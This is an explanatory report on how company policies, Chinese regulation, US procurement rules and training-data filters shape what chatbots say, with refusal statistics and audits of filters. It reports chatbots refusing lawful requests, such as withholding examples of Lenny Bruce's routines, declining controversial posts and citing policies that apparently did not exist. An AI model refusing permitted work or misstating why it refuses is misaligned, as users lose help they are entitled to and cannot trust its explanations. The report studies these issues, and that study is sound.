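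The newest revision leaves similar room. It groups OpenAI's guidance under five values, including harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That could cover a persuasive article against a vaccine as well as a weapon recipe, since both have foreseeable consequences.

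### False claims, science and hate speech

Usage policies on misinformation mostly restrict content for being false. Of the eight companies that The Future of Free Speech examined, seven restricted misinformation or disinformation in some form, but none explained what harm justified the whole restriction. Google and Mistral mentioned health, and Anthropic and Mistral mentioned elections or civic processes, but these reasons covered only part of what the companies banned. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not define the terms.

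Anthropic's policy was the most detailed. Its list of prohibitions forbade customers to create "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual or entity". The same list forbade them to provide "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues", which covers errors that aren't aimed at anyone. Read literally, that clause would cover a patients' leaflet on the invented sleeping pill Dormavel if Anthropic sided with most specialists. The list gave no test for deciding what is false.

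Bans on misleading health information are the main place where the written rules go beyond safety filtering into epistemic gatekeeping. The companies would presumably answer that medical falsehoods hurt people, and often they do. But a rule that names a specific harm can be limited to that harm. A ban on telling patients to stop taking insulin, for example, is narrower than a ban on misleading health information, and a reader can check whether it works.

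xAI had no misinformation rule. Its terms asked users not to mislead people about the "nature and source" of what Grok, its chatbot, produces. A user could therefore publish a false claim about a virus without breaking that rule, but could not pass off a generated image as a photograph.

OpenAI's specification handles scientific consensus by shaping the answer. The August 2026 revision, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified what the model should do with "false or unsupported premises". A user who asks why a vaccine causes infertility would presumably learn that good studies have found no such effect. That answer still involves a judgement about truth, but the user can see it and argue with it. An October 2025 change concerns people who show signs of delusion or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. This rule applies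 because of the person's mental state, so it is closer to safety filtering than a ban on the same claim for everybody would be.

Companies' rules on hate speech cover offence as well as harm. Anthropic barred inciting violence and promoting discrimination, both of which harm people. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, barred "hateful", "offensive" and "vulgar" content, though "offensive" and "vulgar" describe only how a listener reacts. Google barred "hatred or hate speech" without listing the groups it meant to protect, and reserved the right to make exceptions for education, documentary, science and art. Only Mistral gave a closed list of protected characteristics. xAI again had no rule and warned users that they might encounter coarse language and crude humour.

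### Elections and political disputes

Google and Anthropic have tried to stay neutral on elections in nearly opposite ways. In December 2023, Google announced that it would limit the types of election questions its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, could answer before the 2024 US presidential election. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, took this as a sign that restrictions on chatbots were growing. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude should answer questions about parties, candidates and how to vote, and that it can help democracy if it does so accurately and impartially.

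Declining to answer treats both parties alike and protects a company from the embarrassment of giving a wrong polling date, but it also withholds facts that nobody disputes. A balanced answer gives the user more, but more can go wrong, because somebody has to decide what balance means. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's aim of treating competing viewpoints "with equal depth". That suits a dispute over values, such as how high taxes should be, much better than a question like the safety of a vaccine, where the evidence may be lopsided. An instruction to be objective, like the one in OpenAI's Spec, avoids that problem but depends on the developer's view of what the evidence supports.

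### From refusing to answering

Since 2024 the large American companies have said they want to refuse less. The Future of Free Speech collected several of these statements. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to under 2% with Llama 4. Google said it had worked to reduce refusals of benign requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with high-level information where its predecessor would have refused outright. These are the companies' own figures and descriptions, but they show a change of aim.

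OpenAI also changed its wording for some categories of harmful instruction, from "refusal or extra caution" in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) to "refusal or safe completion" by October. A safe completion is an answer that helps as far as the safety limits allow, where an older model would have declined. OpenAI expects such answers to be more transparent, and they could be if they indicate what has been left out. If they don't, users get an answer with undisclosed omissions instead of a refusal.

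In 2026 both specifications moved towards general principles. Azar describes Anthropic's constitution as a shift away from rigid rules, and OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI also changed some defaults and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar", but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This matters for contested claims, which are the hard cases, because a reader cannot look up how a model will apply "care" or "honesty" to a disputed drug study the way they can look up a rule against bioweapons.

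### Scoring the policies

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, has twice compared companies' policies, judging them against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must follow from a clear written rule, serve a recognised aim such as protecting public health or other people's reputations, and go no further than that aim requires. The treaty binds states, so the think tank applies it to companies by analogy, and it concedes that nobody is sure how the treaty should apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

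In the first comparison, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama read the policies of six chatbots as they stood on 8 January 2024. All six fell short, mainly because their rules on hate speech and misinformation were vague. The pair also asked the chatbots to argue for controversial positions, and reported that they refused more than 40% of these requests. The chatbots often argued for one side of a dispute but not the other.

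The second comparison, published in October 2025, covered eight models. Staff answered 27 questions about each model and sent the answers to the company for comment. A model could score up to 66 points, with a higher score meaning more protection for free expression. The written policies counted for 16 points and a set of test requests for another 16. The remaining 34 covered public commitments, disclosure about training, openness of the model, transparency towards users, and support for languages and AI literacy.

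| Model (company) | Policies (of 16) | Test requests (of 16) | Everything else (of 34) | Total (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11 | 16.0 | 16 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 4 | 12.8 | 23 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 7 | 11.7 | 20 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4 | 14.6 | 20 | 38.6 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 3 | 15.2 | 20 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 4 | 15.2 | 11 | 30.2 |
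| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 3 | 12.8 | 5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 2 | 8.5 | 4 | 14.5 |

Grok ranks first because of the policy column. xAI had no hate speech or misinformation rules, so the staff had none to mark down as vague. Without that column, Grok would drop to fourth, behind the models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Whether the absence of a rule deserves points is debatable. No written rule restricts users, but they also have none to appeal to if the company quietly starts blocking a subject. The next four places span only 1.6 points, so their order means very little.

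For the test, staff sent each model 64 lawful but controversial requests in August and September 2025. In 24 of them they asked for the arguments behind a position, such as the view that Covid-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory, and in 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 supplied the arguments every time, but Claude wrote only 58% of the posts and GPT-5 wrote 68%. Only the two Chinese models refused any requests for arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China.

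The different treatment of arguments and posts suggests that the companies worry more about helping someone spread a view than about explaining it. That worry has some basis, since a customer can publish the same post many times under different names. But a person who wants a single post about a position they sincerely hold gets the same refusal.

All three companies that the think tank had tested in 2024 answered a larger share of requests in 2025. Anthropic went from 36% to 73%, Google from 46% to 91% and OpenAI from 71% to 80%. The second set of requests was larger, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain changes as big as Google's and Anthropic's. Google's result doesn't show whether it kept or changed its election limits, because staff sent the requests through the developer interface and Google had announced the limits for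 its chatbot and search product. However, staff also repeated 12 requests per model by hand and found no significant difference between the two methods.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' objections

OpenAI has been fairly frank about its commercial motives. The third of three goals in its October 2025 Spec was to keep its "license to operate" by protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". This reason for exclusion has no natural limit, because even a true statement or a harmless joke can cause a scandal and a lawsuit.

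Some users are also more at risk than others. OpenAI puts safety first for users aged 13 to 17, "even when it may conflict with other goals". The higher risk to teenagers is a reason to treat them differently, but it gives little support to a rule that also applies to adults.

Companies also fear looking partisan. Anthropic wants Claude to be "seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Fortune noted that the company publicised its work towards this goal while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it calls "woke AI". The legal risk has since grown. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about models that secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons.

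Critics mostly accept the rules on weapons and child abuse and object to the vagueness of the rest. A 2024 essay in Time describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, the American comedian convicted of obscenity in the 1960s. Both chatbots praised Bruce for challenging the limits of free speech but refused to give examples of how he did it. Gemini explained that his words could be "hurtful or even harmful to certain audiences". In applying a rule about offence that is worded as a rule about harm, the chatbots withheld a historical fact from people who had asked for it.

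Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama add that chatbot companies wrote stricter rules than social media platforms did, even though a post on a platform reaches the public automatically and a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who requested it. A company might reply that the public will blame it for an answer its own model composed. This explains the caution, but not why the rules are so vague, because a company worried about blame could still write down what it will not produce and why.

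### Rules and behaviour

A model may not behave as its company's written rules say it should. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and that the public version may not include every detail. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI called the Model Spec partly "a target", and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published a test of how well OpenAI's models follow it. Anthropic similarly warns in *Claude’s constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

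Some refusals also refer to policies that, as far as the Oversight Board could tell, did not exist. When the Board asked for flyers criticising political leaders, some models refused to produce them about Xi Jinping or Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. The refusals referred to a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but the same models then produced the flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles III.

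## What governments require models to say or leave out

Governments also influence what chatbots say, and a company that ignores them can lose a contract or the right to operate. Chinese law lists political content that chatbots open to the public may not produce, and most of these chatbots need official clearance before launch. A July 2025 US executive order sets conditions on the models that federal agencies buy.

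### China's law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023. The CAC had asked for public comments on a draft that April, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public.

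Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of official values the Communist Party promotes. It forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms "the nation's image", undermines national unity or advocates terrorism. It also forbids ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

Some of these bans resemble safety filtering, since a chatbot that writes recruitment material for terrorists could get people killed. The ban on harming the nation's image instead restricts content based on its acceptability. Article 4 makes no exception for true statements, and an accurate account of a massacre harms that image at least as much as an invented one.

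Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025. A provider that later discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

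### How a Chinese company complies

The Measures contain little detail about method, so companies follow a technical standard. The current one, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. It lists 31 risks: eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list doesn't explicitly include instructions for making weapons, although the entries on terrorism and national security might cover them.

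A company that follows the standard goes through roughly these steps:

1. Before collecting text from a website or other source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which means nearly all of the 31 risks, it must leave out the entire source. It samples the text again after collection.
2. It filters all the remaining text with keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and staff should update it weekly. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be clean.
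3. It trains the model to give safer answers, for example with sample answers that one person has labelled and another has reviewed.
4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every risk.
5. It prepares at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not. The model must refuse 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. With the smallest permitted samples, 300 from each, that means at least 285 refusals in one and at most 15 in the other.
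6. It submits its assessment when it files with the regulator. An earlier version of the standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required signatures from the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality.
7. After release, it screens what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and reassesses the model after important updates.

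The 2025 standard sets the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark in its main text, but puts the sizes of the question sets and the refusal thresholds in an appendix "for reference". TC260 had previously included the refusal thresholds in its requirements. The translators of the 2025 version doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry, but CEIAS says the standards are "not merely advisory" because providers need approval to launch.

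The source rule removes a lot of text that nobody objects to. If 600 of 10,000 posts on a history forum discuss a banned protest, the forum is over the limit, and the rule also excludes the other 9,400 posts. The 2024 version also banned training on any information that China blocks online. The new version has no such clause, but the filters probably remove much of the same material.

The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with health and other subjects. A company therefore cannot pass the test by having its model refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model's answers must also avoid all 31 risks, so the simplest way to pass is to answer but leave out the forbidden parts. The test may miss excessive caution because, as CEIAS points out, companies probably write the harmless questions themselves and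 can choose easy ones.

Another clause affects contested claims unrelated to politics. It requires providers to make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". For the invented sleeping pill Dormavel, an answer that mentions the small study on memory loss departs from the mainstream view. The clause gives the developer a reason to train the model not to give that answer, although it doesn't forbid it.

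The CAC may require more than the standard does. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 news report that the CAC requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, both at least ten times the standard's minimums. About half of those prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also describe how the party newspaper People's Daily offers developers a "mainstream values corpus" of training text that party leaders consider safe.

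### Enforcement and the 2025 campaign

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the system as delegated censorship, in which companies do the filtering and the CAC supervises them. Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators can impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that Pan and Xu quote, specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing on answers to politically sensitive questions.

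From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against "the abuse of AI technology". According to the CAC's summary, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for its web crawling, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that blocks "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The campaign therefore covered both the data used to train models and the output they can produce. However, the CAC has an interest in appearing effective, and its summary does not show how much either change altered the models' answers.

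Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention in models, or of state-aligned models under development, in five other countries: Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. The order is meant to stop agencies buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including diversity, equity and inclusion, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). On 11 December, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), instructing agencies how to apply the order's two principles.

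The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". When scientists still disagree about a question, models must therefore include more information in their answers. A chatbot that listed Dormavel's risks without mentioning the memory study would arguably not meet this requirement.

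The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier could therefore sell a model with an openly conservative or progressive system prompt, but not one with a hidden slant.

The memo binds executive departments, independent agencies and government-owned corporations, and affects companies only through their contracts. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration, or to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow the principles in those systems. Agencies also have some discretion. For example, truthfulness matters more than political neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

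Agencies must ask suppliers for a usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, they can also request system prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules, among other information. A contracting officer could learn from these disclosures that a model omits something. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires two years after its issue date unless the budget director extends it.

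### What followed in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the principles into a contract clause in May. It defines neutrality more broadly than the order does. By default, a model must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Suppliers must test for bias, using "prompt pairs" where feasible, such as matching requests to argue for and against a higher minimum wage. If a supplier breaches the clause, the department sends written notice and allows time for corrections. It can then withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance evaluation or seek termination.

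The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, changed its AI procurement clause considerably between the March and June drafts. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) notes that the March draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that suppliers could not program models to favour. Suppliers whose contracts ended for non-compliance could also have to pay for removing the system. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft dropped the mention of DEI, made suppliers liable for those costs only if they failed to fix a problem after written notice, and required the government to explain its finding.

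Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft of GSA's AI contract clause, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main points of contention (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued a final version, effective 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and GSA plans formal rulemaking later.

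Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use at any time. Suppliers therefore no longer promise neutrality, but officials can still count a lack of it against a model and have more freedom to decide what neutrality means.

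These rules affect only what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on secretly distorted answers also concerns products for the public.

### Is a neutrality rule itself gatekeeping?

The order's defenders can argue that the government is acting as a customer. Any buyer may ask for a tool without a hidden slant, and a company that declines can still sell its model to everyone else. The order permits judgements that users can see or request, so it largely prohibits concealment and does not ban the ideas themselves.

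The main difficulty is that officials have to decide which ideas count as dogma. The order's general wording would apply equally to a model that secretly favoured DEI and one that secretly opposed it. But its named example, DEI, comes from only one side of the debate, and a cautious supplier will pay more attention to the example. DEI also involves factual questions, such as how much of a pay gap discrimination explains, so a supplier that trained its model to avoid the subject would be removing evidence as well as advocacy. GSA eased this problem for its own contracts when it dropped DEI from its clause, but this did not change the order.

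The Department of Energy's clause creates a second difficulty because it requires both truth-seeking and neutrality without saying which takes priority. The belief that a vaccine causes infertility is a viewpoint, so a model that explains why good studies contradict it is truthful but disfavours that viewpoint. An official could object that this answer isn't neutral, or that a vaguer one isn't truth-seeking. Limiting neutrality to values, and leaving factual disputes to the truth-seeking principle, would remove most of the conflict.

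Whether the order, a purchasing rule, also affects what the public reads will depend largely on whether companies change one model for all their customers to avoid maintaining two. They could instead give government users a separate system prompt, which takes little work, and Anthropic already gives different customers different safeguards on identical weights.

### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
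|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers |
| What the rules target | Content on a list that includes political criticism, discrimination, obscenity and false information | Untruthful answers and hidden partisan judgements |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and prosecution if there is a crime | Unpaid corrective work, withheld payment, suspended use, loss of the contract |
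| What outsiders can see | The law and the standard, but not the keyword lists or test questions | The memo and the contract clauses, but suppliers' disclosures go to the agency |
| Room for challenge | Complaint channels, but no appeal procedure in the Measures | Notice and time to correct under the Department of Energy's clause; users can report bad answers |

The American and Chinese rules differ most in their reach. The American principles apply to models that federal agencies buy, and the public can still use others. The Chinese rules cover every public chatbot, and Article 20 of the Measures provides for technical action against foreign services that don't comply. China had already begun blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Unlike the American principles, the Chinese rules also protect the government from criticism.

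The Chinese central government's Measures let users report services that break the rules. Most of the rules prohibit content, so most complaints would presumably lead to more removal. A user could in theory cite the accuracy requirement to complain about an omission, but not if the missing fact harms the nation's image. American suppliers, by contrast, have some protection against a mistaken finding of bias, although GSA's power to suspend a model at any time weakens that protection.

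### Linking a law to a model's answers

A law is good evidence of what a government wants, and the standard's pass marks show how strictly China's regulators expect to test for it. Neither proves that a company complied or that the rule caused a particular answer. Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than foreign ones do, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation is the cause. Decades of censorship have left little Chinese text online about some protests, so a model could lack the facts even if its developer removed nothing. Differences in markets and engineering between countries could also contribute.

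A law's written scope does not reliably predict its effects. CEIAS found that some Chinese models recited official Chinese positions when asked about other countries' politics, and the Oversight Board found that restrictions were spreading abroad.

In February 2025, five months before the US order on government AI purchasing, OpenAI promised users more freedom to discuss controversial topics. The order therefore cannot have caused that change, although the new administration's views may have. To measure the effect of the purchasing rules, a researcher would need to ask the government and public versions of a model the same questions before and after its supplier accepted a contract clause.

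## What filters remove from training text

Laws and company policies specify what a model should omit from its answers, but they provide very little information about what is missing from its training text. To find out, researchers have run published filters on ordinary web text and examined what the filters removed.

### How each filter works

A word blocklist removes every document that contains a listed word, however the word is used. A web-address blocklist removes documents based on the site they come from, regardless of their text. The pipeline for *FLUX* (2026), an open collection of training text, rejects any page whose domain is on a public list called UT1 before it examines the content. It then checks the address itself for rude words.

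A toxicity classifier scores each text, and the developer removes any that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier is trained on examples labelled by people, it can take some context into account, but it also reflects the labellers' values. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective, a widely used classifier, marks some neutral text as toxic but is far more accurate than word-based rules.

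A quality filter scores how closely a text resembles a reference collection. According to *AboutMe* (2024), which used websites' descriptions of themselves to study such filters, the makers of RedPajama, an open training collection, set a cut-off of 0.25, while GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores. Sampling lets in a few of the unusual pages that a cut-off would exclude.

In an invented example, a developer filters three documents: a hospital's page about chlamydia tests, a forum post that threatens a woman and calls her "sex-mad", and another post that calls her family vermin who should be driven out of town. The developer uses a word list that includes "sex" and removes anything with a toxicity score of 0.8 or more.

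| | Word blocklist | Address blocklist | Toxicity classifier | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital page | Removed: contains "sex" | Kept | Kept: scores 0.05 | Kept: reads like Wikipedia |
| Post with "sex-mad" | Removed: contains "sex" | Kept: forum not listed | Removed: scores 0.95 | Removed: reads like chat |
| Post with "vermin" | Kept: no listed word | Kept: forum not listed | Removed: scores 0.85 | Removed: reads like chat |

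The word list removes both the hospital page and the first threat, but passes the vermin post, which is at least as abusive as the threat. The quality filter classifies all three correctly, but only by luck, since it would pass the vermin post if somebody rewrote it as a well-edited essay.

### The word list behind C4

The best-known audit of a word blocklist concerns C4, a collection of English web text that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The researchers dropped any page containing a word from a public "bad words" list, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A missing suggestion barely affects a search user, so there was little reason to make the list precise.

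Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). On average, the removed documents were more than three times as long as those that remained. This would be expected because a single listed word is enough to remove a document, and a long court judgment has many more chances to contain one than a short advertisement does.

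The team then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Not all of the remaining 69% was harmless, since the list also targets slurs and swearing, which can appear in a document on any subject.

The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of the removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the exceptions included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage, a disputed issue in many countries at the time.

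The largest differences were between dialects. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The software had learned these categories from tweets, so its labels are only a rough guide for longer web pages. Because the blocklist matches words and not grammar, documents in the first two groups must have been more likely to contain listed words. Dodge and colleagues point out that some of those words are slurs that give less offence when Black speakers use them. They recommended against using word blocklists to build web collections.

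### What developers disclose

Dodge and colleagues could do this work because the C4 filters were public. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked at how common that is. They surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets and sorted what they found into eight approaches to harmful text:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books;
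- starting from pages that people have recommended, for example on Reddit;
- quality filters;
- toxicity classifiers;
- word lists and similar rules;
- web-address blocklists;
- involving people directly, for example to choose sites worth crawling;
- following an internal safety policy whose details the developer does not publish.

Early models such as Google's BERT were trained on text from trusted sources, and their developers took no further steps to remove harmful text. Some later developers published their filters and even their unfiltered data, but disclosure has since declined. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of a filtering strategy in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. In a short paragraph of its report on the Gemma models, Google said it used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", without separating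 the two reasons for removal.

A developer may have filtered its training text even if its report doesn't mention filtering. DeepSeek, for instance, helped draft the Chinese standard that calls for keyword filtering.

### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl text from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They searched the documents for named people and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. In their study, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table gives the average number of mentions per sample and the share that each filter removed.

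| | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 22,185 | 85,276 | 5,292 | 15,272 |
| **Word lists** | | | | |
| Shutterstock (the C4 list) | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase (slurs) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| **Toxicity classifiers** | | | | |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
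| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| **Quality filters** | | | | |
| Trained on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Trained on pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed under 5% of mentions in every group, while quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. Within each origin, the word lists and classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, except that Perspective removed the same share for post-colonial men and women. The quality filters removed a larger share of mentions of men.

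Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically worsens the underrepresentation of women. The direction is clear, but the effect is small, and most of the imbalance existed before filtering. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and by the table's figures they would make up 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. The Reddit-based quality filter would raise their share to nearly 25%.

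Pornography seems to explain part of the loss of text about women. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and classifiers removed most often was "pornographic actor", which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Other losses look like errors. Many of the Hatebase matches were for "married to", a phrase from ordinary biographies, and the Shutterstock list's most frequent matches included "dick", which is also a man's first name.

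Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged as toxic. A developer who switches from one classifier to the other therefore removes largely different text while describing the method in the same words.

Quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones. Developers therefore can't justify quality filters built like these as safety measures.

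The test covers only people famous enough to be in Wikidata, and it applies the word lists to individual sentences, whereas C4's rule drops the entire document. The two quality filters are simple reconstructions of methods used for GPT-3 and other models, and a current commercial filter may behave differently.

### Two readers who would have kept most of it

Counting removals does not show whether the text should have been removed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge that. They first ran four filters over Common Crawl sentences: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, the toxicity classifier that the Allen Institute shipped with its Dolma collection, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also ran the same sentences through three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and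 the academic model MD-Judge. Two linguistics students then labelled 500 of the sentences according to whether they would remove them, and could note what harm might follow from keeping each one and from removing it.

The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These figures don't give the error rate of filtering in general, because the team deliberately picked many hard cases, sentences on which the systems disagreed, and because two students from one university group can't represent the public. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Still, the gap between the students and the software is wide enough that a different pair of reviewers would probably not close it.

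The students wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical information. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged as toxic, described how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it. The students also wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints, and to remove 17 because they were politically slanted. One of the 54 accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners and increase their vote. None of the four filters flagged that sentence, but all three guardrails did. One student objected that removing it would mean the "loss of some political points of view".

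The same pattern appears in a larger set of more than 250,000 sentences that no filter had flagged. Of Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts on these sentences, 22.8% were for politically sensitive content. The pretraining filters in this audit looked for slurs, abuse and sex, so they let through political opinions expressed in clean language. The guardrails prohibit a much broader range of subjects. But developers build guardrails to check conversations, and the researchers tested them on isolated sentences from the web, so the verdicts don't show how often a chatbot's users would be blocked.

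The study also compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, and the three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. According to the paper's description, these rates come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for ordinary web text. The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, and the other two filters flagged both at nearly the same rate.

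For Central America, the Shutterstock list reached 99.3% and Llama-Guard 95.9%, while the Dolma classifier stayed at 8.1%. Figures so close to 100% suggest that many of the sentences came from one type of page, perhaps adult advertising that repeats a nationality. If so, the two high figures reflect that advertising more than the region.

### Filtering by the reputation of the source

Word lists and toxicity classifiers affect contested claims only incidentally. A filter based on source reputation would affect them directly, because claims that most experts reject tend to appear on sites that experts distrust.

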